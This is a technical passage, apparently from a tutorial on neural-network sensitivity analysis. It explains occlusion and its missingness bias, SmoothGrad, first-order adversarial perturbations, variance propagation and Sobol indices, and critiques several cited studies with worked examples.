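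The result also depends on the value used to cover a pixel. The earlier row of pixels 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 had pooled values of 9, 0. Covering the fourth pixel with black makes the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 9. The feature map becomes 0, 9, −9, 9, and the pooled values become 9, 9. The black cover has added an edge, although it was supposed to remove information. A grey of 4.5 adds a weaker edge. A fill of 9 changes nothing, which makes the pixel look irrelevant.

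Lindl and colleagues used a photograph of a sticking plaster to test eight ways of choosing the constant colour that replaces each patch, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them. They attribute such failures to fill colours that resemble what they replace, and to patches whose outline reveals their content.

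### Off-distribution inputs

The main objection to occlusion is that a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may change because of the square itself, regardless of what it covers.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passing the images to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling when some of its patches were blacked out. This happened whether they removed the patches with the highest saliency, those with the lowest, or a random selection. When they blacked out a random half of every image in the dataset, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", the last of which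 looks a bit like a photograph with black squares scattered over it.

The damage seems to grow with the area covered. When a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. This is a bigger problem for LIME, which covers many patches at once, than for a single sliding square. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and found that the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

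The errors can also be biased towards one class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Anyone who read these changes as sensitivities would conclude that the network relies on healthy tissue to detect tumours.

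Changing the inputs in tabular data can cause the same problem. Pizarroso and colleagues describe an older method that adds noise to one input at a time, keeps the others constant and records how much the prediction error changes. They object to Lek's profile method because the fixed values it uses for the other inputs can create cases that the data do not contain. A later version instead uses typical combinations of values, found by clustering the training data.

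### More realistic replacements

The region can instead be replaced with something more natural. Blurring takes the least computation. It removes detail and keeps the broad colours, but a blurred patch in a sharp photograph is still unusual. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted, blurred or averaged out randomly chosen pixels. They show examples of all three in which the prediction changed although most of the content remained visible, both for a ResNet and for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

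Inpainting uses a second network to fill the removed part of the image with plausible content. According to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers in medical imaging have used it to replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This comes much closer to answering a doctor's question of what the network would have predicted for the same patient without the lesion.

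Lindl and colleagues used an inpainting network called LaMa in LIME and compared the altered images with 10,000 real ones. They measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a classifier computes from two sets of images, and lower is better. LaMa scored 6.7, filling each patch with its mean colour scored 30.5, and an older inpainting network scored 56.5, so inpainting isn't always more realistic than a flat colour.

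A good score doesn't guarantee a useful replacement either. In one photograph, the patches over three rose hips left thin rims of the fruit uncovered, and LaMa used the rims to paint the rose hips back in. A perfect reconstruction would give an excellent distance but a sensitivity of zero. Widening the mask by a few pixels solved the problem here. Over 100 images and one classifier, LaMa produced somewhat better explanations than flat colours on the chosen quality measure, but the rankings varied slightly more between runs and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

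To compare explanation methods, Cohen and colleagues avoid reconstruction by instructing the image generator to paint the network's second most likely class into the gap. This works only for classes that the generator can draw. They fill at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds a new object. The method also measures the effect of replacing a region with something else rather than the effect of removing it.

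Another option is to draw replacements from the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a method that averages the output over values that are likely given the rest of the image, though this requires a model of which values are likely.

Realistic replacements can hide the network's use of an input, and better generators will not fix this. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data, and a network's output is $x_1$. Any realistic replacement for $x_1$ has to match $x_2$, so the value stays the same and the measured sensitivity is zero. An unrealistic replacement changes the output, which shows that the network uses $x_1$. Realistic replacements measure how much the output depends on information that the rest of the input does not supply. To find out which inputs the network uses in its computation, an analyst sometimes has to test a combination that never occurs in the data.

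Some researchers change the network instead of the fill. A vision transformer can skip a patch, and Jain and colleagues found that a transformer that did this mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. Convolutional networks can't skip patches because their filters need a complete grid. Sridhar and colleagues keep the network unchanged and add a linear correction to its logits, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the originals. The correction greatly reduced the skew in several medical datasets, while replacement fills gave inconsistent results. But the sensitivities then describe the corrected classifier, which may not be the one in use.

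### Averaging gradients over noise

Perturbation and gradients can also work together. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to know why saliency maps are so speckled. They took a photograph and added noise too faint to see, in small steps. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. They suspected that much of the speckle came from these swings, and proposed averaging the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

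$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k), \qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. To see what the average estimates, define a smoothed function whose value at each point is the average of $f$ over the noisy points around it:

$$f_\sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon})]$$

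This is an average of many shifted copies of $f$. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon})]$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a different function. At (2, 1) in the small network, on the border where $h_2$ switches on, the gradient is (6, −3) on one side and (4, −5) on the other. With a little noise, half the noisy copies of the input fall on each side, so SmoothGrad gives the average, (5, −4).

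Averaging also nearly removes the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x)$. With noise of standard deviation 0.005, it multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, which reduces the ripple's largest effect on the derivative from 10 to below 0.0001.

The identity holds only when the derivatives are averaged with their signs. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging absolute values, a common variant, does not give the gradient of any smoothed function. If a derivative is +10 in half the copies and −10 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 10.

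The same vector is also available without any derivatives. For Gaussian noise, a least-squares formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey reduces to

$$\nabla f_\sigma(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\,\big(f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}) - f(\mathbf{x})\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side uses only changes in the output. Perturbing every input at random and fitting a straight line to the results converges to the same answer as SmoothGrad as the number of samples grows. For images, this needs far more samples than SmoothGrad, because each run returns one number while each backward pass returns 150,528.

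Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They inspected 200 random images and judged the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than the raw ones. They had no ground truth to check the maps against, and they call their explanation of the speckle a conjecture. This much noise is also easy to see, so the smoothed map describes the network's average behaviour over a wide neighbourhood of grainy images, which may also be off-distribution.

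Some of these copies are not valid images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, noise of 15% pushes a pixel with a value of 250 past the maximum about 45% of the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid copies.

### Many tiny changes at once

Random noise mostly cancels out. Suppose instead that someone chooses the change to every input deliberately, but may move none of them by more than $\varepsilon$. To first order, a change $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ moves the output by

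$$\nabla f \cdot \boldsymbol{\eta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\eta_i$$

Each term is largest when $\eta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as the derivative. The largest first-order change is therefore

$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} \nabla f \cdot \boldsymbol{\eta} = \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For the small network at (1, 1) with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.1 × (6 + 3) = 0.9, which is why the output rose from 3 to 3.9 in the earlier example.

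For an image with 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1, a mean absolute derivative of 0.001 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, changing one input by $\varepsilon$ moves the output by about 0.00001 on average. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the output is the difference between the top two logits and starts at 1, it falls to about −0.5, and the predicted class changes. If there are only two classes, the probability of the original class drops from 73% to 38%. No pixel value changes by more than 1% of its range, which is very hard to see.

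The effect depends strongly on the directions of the changes. If every derivative has the same size and the signs of the changes are random, the typical effect is only about 0.004, because the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A grey square 32 pixels wide that shifts every value beneath it by 0.5 also has a first-order limit of about 1.5, but it is easy to see.

A saliency map does not show this. It shows the relative sizes of the derivatives, but rescaling its brightness discards the sum of their absolute values. For a linear classifier, that sum determines how fragile the answer is. Moving each input by the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights brings the score to zero, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses twice that step to reverse the score's sign. In the example above, a step of 0.0066 brings the score to zero, which is less than two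 of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary digital image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this reasoning to explain why imperceptible changes can make a network misclassify an image. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows the gradient of the training error rather than the gradient of a logit. The attack changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On handwritten digits, with a much more visible $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

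For a deep network, the bound is only an approximation, because changing every input can switch many neurons on or off. Early ImageNet results reported in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) suggest that the approximation becomes inaccurate for larger steps. A single gradient-sign step produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32, on a scale of 0 to 255, even though the first-order change grows sixteenfold over that range.

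The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training produces derivatives that add up to so much. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave too linearly because linear behaviour makes them easier to train. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists rival explanations, including that adversarial images lie in rare pockets of the input space and that networks rely on features that predict the class but are easily disturbed.

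A network with many inputs is not necessarily fragile. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial images to a digit classifier's training, its error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations left the error between 86% and 90%.

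## From uncertain inputs to an uncertain output

An attacker looks for the worst small change to an input. Someone whose thermometer may read too high or too low instead wants to know how far off the prediction could be as a result, and which input contributes most to that uncertainty.

### The first-order variance rule

If the errors are small, the gradient answers both questions. Suppose each input $x_i$ varies around a mean $\mu_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. By the same first-order expansion as before, the output near the means is roughly the constant $f(\boldsymbol{\mu})$ plus each derivative times the deviation $x_i - \mu_i$. The constant has no variance. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent quantities add. If the inputs are independent, then

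$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The small network has the gradient (6, −3) at (1, 1). If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $x_2$ one of 0.3, their variance terms are 36 × 0.01 = 0.36 and 9 × 0.09 = 0.81. The output's variance is about 1.17, and its standard deviation is about 1.08. $x_2$ contributes 69% of the variance, even though its derivative is half the size of $x_1$'s, because its standard deviation is three times as large.

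The rule is nearly exact here because the network stays linear unless $h_1$ switches off or $h_2$ switches on, which happens less than 0.4% of the time if the inputs are normally distributed. With both standard deviations three times as large, the rule gives a variance of 10.5. The true value is about 8.6, because $h_1$ is off in about 18% of cases and the output stops falling whenever it is off.

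How quickly the rule breaks down depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) found that linearising leaky ReLU networks gave accurate output statistics even for large input perturbations, and confirmed this by random sampling on one multi-layer network. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) builds on that result and adds that the linearisation is exact as long as no neuron crosses from one slope to the other.

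Another option is to avoid linearising. Consider a ReLU neuron whose sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Software reports a slope of 0 at the mean, so the first-order rule gives the neuron's output a mean and variance of 0. The actual mean is 0.40 and the actual variance is 0.34. Formulas for these quantities exist for several activation functions. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) use them in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* to carry means and covariances from layer to layer without sampling. This gives the spread of the output, but finding each input's share of it takes further work.

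### Correlated inputs

If the inputs are correlated, the variance has an extra term for each pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

Suppose the two inputs of the small network have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, and the extra term is 2 × 6 × (−3) × 0.015 = −0.54. The variance falls from 1.17 to 0.63 because the inputs tend to be too high or too low together, and their effects on the output then partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the variance to 1.71.

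The extra term depends on both inputs, so the percentages no longer show each input's share of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the term for $x_2$ alone is 0.81, which is 129% of the total variance. The total is still a good estimate of the output's uncertainty, but there is no unique way to divide it between the inputs.

For a network with several outputs, the same rule in matrix form is $J\,\Sigma\,J^T$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the inputs. *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy* (2021) applies this kind of linear propagation to a network that turns a measured signal into a distribution of molecular distances, to calculate a margin of error for every point on the distribution. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) applies the rule to explanations, to estimate how much they would vary if their inputs were noisy.

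### Summarising derivatives over a dataset

All of this depends on the gradient at one point. To describe a network's behaviour over a whole dataset, an obvious approach is to compute the derivative at every data point and summarise the results. Pizarroso and colleagues use three summaries. If $s_j$ is the derivative with respect to one input at data point $j$, and there are $N$ data points, they are

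$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (s_j - \text{mean})^2}, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The square of the derivative's root mean square (RMS) is the square of its mean plus the square of its standard deviation. The RMS is therefore large if the derivative is consistently large or varies a lot.

Their test data has three independent inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output is

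$$Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$$

plus a little random noise. $X_3$ has no effect on it. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is $2X_1$, which is positive half the time and negative half the time. Its mean is 0, but its standard deviation and RMS are both 2. The derivative with respect to $X_2$ is always −0.5, so its mean is −0.5, its standard deviation is 0 and its RMS is 0.5. For $X_3$, all three are 0.

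Pizarroso and colleagues read the mean and standard deviation together, because the mean alone would make $X_1$ look as irrelevant as $X_3$. If both are near zero, the input has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear. If the standard deviation is clearly above zero, they call the effect nonlinear.

That last rule is too simple, because a large standard deviation of the derivative can mean that an input's effect depends on its own value or on the other inputs. For example, in $y = x_1x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which varies between data points even though the output is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$. You can usually distinguish the two cases by plotting the derivative against the input's own value.

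"Near zero" also needs a threshold, which Pizarroso and colleagues say is not trivial to choose. After training on this data, their network had an RMS of about 0.03 for $X_3$ instead of 0. The network had learned the general shape of the function, but at the two data points for which they print the derivatives, the derivative for $X_2$ was −0.45 and −0.35 instead of −0.5, errors of 10% and 30%.

An average can also hide an input that matters only in rare cases. Suppose one input has a derivative of 0.5 everywhere, and another has a derivative of 4 at 1% of the data points and 0 at the rest. The RMS values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the input with the weak but constant effect ranks higher. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, address this with a family of averages:

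$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j |s_j|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $M_\alpha$ is the mean absolute derivative, with $\alpha = 2$ it is the RMS, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. Each input has its own curve of $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$. In the example, the curve for the constant input is flat at 0.5, while the other rises from 0.04 towards 4. A steep rise is a reason to look at the data points responsible for it, since the right-hand end of the curve may depend on a single outlier.

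### Sobol indices

These summaries describe slopes, which do not directly give shares of the output's variation. The first-order rule gives shares, but it uses the slope at only one point. In the example above, the obvious choice is the mean of the inputs, (0, 0), where the gradient is (0, −0.5). The rule therefore gives a variance of 0.25, all of it from $X_2$.

The true variance is much larger. For standard normal inputs, $X_1^2$ has a variance of 2 and $-0.5X_2$ has a variance of 0.25, so the total without the noise is 2.25, and $X_1$ accounts for 89% of it. The rule assigned $X_1$ no variance because the parabola is flat at (0, 0). Choosing another point doesn't solve the problem. At (1, 0), the rule gives a variance of 4.25, almost twice the true value.

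Sobol indices work with the variance directly. The first-order index of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]$ is the average output for a given value of $x_i$, with the other inputs varying as usual. If this average changes a lot as $x_i$ changes, the index is high. In the example, the average output for a given $X_1$ is $X_1^2$, so $S_1$ = 2/2.25 = 0.89, and $S_2$ = 0.11.

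An input can also act only in combination with others. If $y = x_1x_2$ and both inputs are independent standard normals, the average output is 0 whatever the value of $x_1$, because $x_2$ is as often negative as positive. Both first-order indices are 0, although the output depends on nothing else. The total index includes such interactions:

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

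The symbol $\mathbf{x}_{\sim i}$ means all the inputs except $x_i$, so the total index is the share of variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. For $y = x_1x_2$, both total indices are 1. They add up to 2 because each counts the shared interaction in full. If the inputs are independent, an input's total index is at least as large as its first-order index, and the difference measures its interactions with other inputs.

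Papers often describe the total index loosely. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) uses Sobol indices to find the scales of motion that matter most to a network inside a turbulence model. It describes the subtracted term as the variance of the output while $x_i$ stays fixed. Taken literally, and with that variance averaged over the values of $x_i$, this description gives the first-order index instead of the total index. For $y = x_1x_2$, the result is 0 instead of 1.

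The theory behind the indices splits the function into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

If the inputs are independent, this split is unique and the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. If they are dependent, the indices can be very misleading. Consider again the network whose output is $x_1$, and suppose a second input $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Knowing $x_2$ fixes the output, so $x_2$ has a first-order index of 1, though the network ignores it. Knowing $x_2$ also leaves no variance for $x_1$ to explain, so $x_1$ has a total index of 0, though it is the only input the network uses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions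 that explanation methods still handle poorly in engineering.

### Estimating the indices

For a trained network, nobody can work out these averages by hand, so analysts estimate them by sampling. The usual method is pick-freeze. The analyst draws $N$ random inputs, runs the network on them, then redraws only $x_i$ in each one and runs the network again. Half the mean squared change in the output is an estimate of the numerator of the total index:

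$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } x_i \text{ redrawn})\big)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

In the example, redrawing $X_2$ changes the output by $-0.5$ times the difference between two independent standard normals. The mean square of this change is 0.5, and half of that is the expected 0.25. A total Sobol index is therefore an average over many finite perturbations, each as large as a typical difference between two values of the input.

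Estimating both kinds of index for all $d$ inputs takes $N(d+2)$ runs. With $N$ = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs for eight inputs. For the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph, it is about 150 million runs, which take almost 42 hours at 1,000 runs a second. Estimating a separate index for every possible combination of inputs takes far more computation. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the required sample size as $2^d N$, which with the same $N$ is 256,000 for eight inputs and over a billion for twenty.

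### A bound from derivatives

Derivatives are much cheaper, and there is a way to get from them to the Sobol indices. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of input $i$ is the mean squared derivative over the distribution of inputs:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This is the square of the RMS from before, except that the average is over the whole distribution instead of a dataset. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, show that for independent inputs from a wide range of distributions

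$$S_{Ti} \le C_i\,\frac{\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $C_i$ depends only on the distribution of $x_i$. It is $\sigma_i^2$ for a normal distribution and, by an earlier result, $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform distribution from $a$ to $b$. The reason for the bound is that a function can't vary much if its slope is small almost everywhere.

For $X_2$ in the example, the bound is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11, which equals the total index. For $X_1$ it is 4/2.25 = 1.78, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. With normal inputs, the bound is exact for linear functions and becomes looser as a function bends more. For a parabola like $X_1^2$, it is twice the true value.

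| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean derivative | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| RMS derivative | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of variance, first-order rule at (0, 0) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0 |

The bound is mainly used to rule out unimportant inputs. If an input's mean squared derivative over the whole distribution is near zero, its total index must also be near zero. A zero derivative at a single point doesn't guarantee this, as the demand model showed. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes this use as screening that takes little computation, and notes that its effectiveness depends on how tight the inequality is.

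Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on a standard function with 20 inputs, of which only ten have much influence. For the ten weak inputs, the bound never exceeded 0.014. For two of the others, the bounds were 7.98 and 1.53, too high to be useful, while the total indices were 0.165 and 0.055. Estimating the Sobol indices took 4.4 million function evaluations, compared with 210,000 for the derivatives. Lamboni and colleagues estimated each derivative by slightly changing one input at a time, so using backpropagation on a neural network would make the difference even larger.

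They also applied it to a simple model of a river flooding over a dyke. The annual maximum flow had the largest total index, 0.35, but its mean squared derivative was only about 0.000001, compared with 0.84 for the height of the bank, whose total index was 0.04. Flow is measured in cubic metres per second and runs into the thousands, so one extra unit hardly changes the output. Multiplying by $C_i$ corrected for the units and ranked the flow first, as the total index had. The flow's bound was 2.8, which is meaningless as a share because a share can't exceed 1.

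For large networks, the speckle in gradients may be a bigger problem. Suppose a trained network adds the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(1000X_3)$, to the output in the example. The ripple accounts for only about 0.00002 of the variance, but its mean squared derivative is 50, so the bound for $X_3$ rises to 22. If the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate as much as Smilkov and colleagues found, the bound will rarely be low enough to show that a pixel is unimportant.

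### Eight measurements and a diabetes diagnosis

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) computes Sobol indices for a network small enough for the method to be practical, then checks the resulting ranking of inputs by retraining. (The paper also studies a large image network with local methods.) The small network has one hidden layer of ten neurons and predicts whether a patient has diabetes from eight measurements: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), age, and a score for family history. After training on 500 patients, it classified 82.5% of 200 other patients correctly.

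They estimated the indices from 65,536 quasi-random points, which cover the input space more evenly than random ones. Glucose, BMI and age had the largest first-order indices. They then trained new networks of the same design on fewer inputs. Accuracy was about 80% with glucose, BMI, age and insulin, and about 69% with the other four inputs. They conclude that the study confirmed that the Sobol method is correct for this purpose.

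The retraining is a good idea because it tests the ranking against something outside the network. But the test set is too small to show whether removing four inputs did any harm. The drop in accuracy from 82.5% to 80% is a difference of five patients out of 200, and an accuracy near 80% on that many patients has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The network also did better on the test patients than on its training patients, where it scored 77.9%, which suggests that the test set happened to be easy.

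The 11-point gap between the two sets of four inputs is probably real. But these sets are only one of many possible pairs, and the better set contains glucose. If glucose accounts for most of the accuracy, then glucose with any three other inputs might also reach 80%, and the result would be little evidence for the rest of the ranking. The share of patients without diabetes would also be a useful baseline, since always answering "no" would achieve that accuracy, but the paper doesn't give it.

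Retraining also measures something different from Sobol indices, which describe how the original network uses its inputs. A retrained network can make up for a missing input if the others carry the same information. Age and number of pregnancies, for example, are bound to be correlated, so a network without one can partly infer it from the other. An input could therefore have a high index in the original network even if a network retrained without it performs nearly as well.

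The correlation also affects the indices. SALib, the software that Miao and Matveev used, normally draws each input independently, which would produce 21-year-olds with ten pregnancies. The output's variance then includes variation in the network's outputs for patients who don't exist. As the demand model showed, an index means little without the input distribution, which the paper doesn't state.

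Some of the data also looks wrong. Of the five patients the paper prints as examples, three have an insulin level of 0 and one has a skin thickness of 0. Skin thickness can't be 0, so these zeros appear to stand for missing values. If so, the network's sensitivity to insulin partly reflects whether insulin was measured at all.

Miao and Matveev found that the indices stabilized as they increased the sample from 128 points to 65,536. With more points, the indices describe this one network more precisely under the chosen distribution. But the extra points don't add any patients, so they can't reduce the uncertainty about whether a network trained on another 500 people would rank the inputs the same way.

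### Fewer inputs for image classifiers

Miao and Matveev call the Sobol method practically impossible to apply to large convolutional networks. This is true if every pixel is an input, but an analyst can choose other inputs. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, kept one photograph fixed and varied its brightness, rotation and tilt. These three inputs replace 50,176 pixels, and they are the ones a factory engineer is likely to ask about. They can also vary independently, unlike neighbouring pixels.

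To save runs, they replaced the network with a polynomial. Polynomial chaos writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under the chosen input distribution. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the variances of its terms, and the Sobol indices follow from the weights. The example from before takes one line:

$$X_1^2 - 0.5X_2 = 1 + 1\cdot(X_1^2 - 1) - 0.5\cdot X_2$$

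For standard normal inputs, the polynomials $X_1^2 - 1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated and have variances of 2 and 1. Multiplying these variances by the squared weights gives 2 and 0.25, the same numbers as before. A polynomial of order four in three inputs has only 35 weights to fit, but even a quadratic in 50,176 pixels has more than a billion.

Their first network was ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11.7 million parameters, which they had trained further to recognise defects in welds. They made 1,000 altered versions of one image, with brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, rotation up to 30 degrees and tilt up to 20 degrees either way. They fitted the polynomial to $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, since a polynomial can't be confined to values between 0 and 1.

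Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. The remaining 35% came from interactions, the largest of which was between brightness and tilt, at 16%. The terms that involve tilt add up to a total index of 0.69. (The paper's text gives 0.03 each for brightness and rotation, but its table gives 0.03 for the interaction between them.) Changing one factor at a time from the original photograph would have missed the interactions.

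In a second test, they took 100 photographs of a BMW emblem, physically rotating it and changing the lighting, for a classifier used in BMW's factories. Rotation accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 23% and their interaction for 40%. These shares are rougher estimates because the polynomial fit worse here, with a relative error of 0.23 compared with 0.057 for the weld.

The ranges for the weld images were also very wide. A brightness factor of 0 gives a completely black image, and the weld classifier's training data included no brightened, rotated or tilted images. Limiting brightness to what the factory's lamps can produce would probably lower its share. Bahr and colleagues leave open whether the indices for one image hold for others.

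The inputs can also be concepts instead of pixels. *FACE* (2025) extracts a set of concepts from a network's internal values and computes a total Sobol index for each one, so the indices are only as meaningful as the concepts.

### Estimating from runs that already exist

Pick-freeze requires control over the inputs, because it redraws one and holds the rest fixed. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) studied analog chips, where this is impossible. These chips store each weight of a network as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Programming the devices is imprecise, so every weight is slightly off. Greater precision takes more energy, and they wanted to know which weights were worth the extra energy. The uncertain inputs are the network's weights, not its data, and nobody can set a weight's error to a chosen value.

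A given-data estimator works with whatever runs are available. To find the index of $x_i$, it sorts the runs into bins by the value of $x_i$ and calculates the variance of the output within each bin. Inside a narrow bin $x_i$ is almost constant, so this variance comes from the other inputs. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the average within-bin variance to the total variance. In the earlier example, the outputs of the runs with $X_1$ close to 1 differ only because of $X_2$ and have a variance of about 0.25, which gives $X_1$ an index of 1 − 0.25/2.25 = 0.89. The estimator uses the same $N$ runs for every input, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of inputs.

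If a bin is too wide, $x_i$ still changes the output within it, and the estimated index is too low. Most earlier estimators put equal numbers of runs in each bin, which makes the outer bins very wide when $x_i$ is normally distributed. For a test function with a squared input, Portone and colleagues found that this caused a clear bias even with 100,000 runs, and that bins of equal width largely avoided it.

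Sampling noise becomes a problem when there are many inputs. In a test with 1,000 inputs, the true first-order indices added up to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates added up to 4.37, because hundreds of indices near zero each came out slightly too high. A true index can't be negative, so the negative estimates must be noise. Portone and colleagues estimate the noise level from the spread of these negative estimates and discard every index below four times that level.

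They applied this to a network with 10,696 weights that detects bright events in satellite images, and simulated 50,000 randomly mis-programmed copies of it. Pick-freeze with a sample of that size would have needed more than 500 million simulations. Only 209 weights had indices distinguishable from noise, and the ten largest indices added up to 0.52. They also tested an image classifier with 174,128 weights, whose average accuracy fell from 88.9% to about 68% because of programming errors. After 750,000 runs, 1,205 of its weights had indices distinguishable from noise, but those indices added up to only 0.28.

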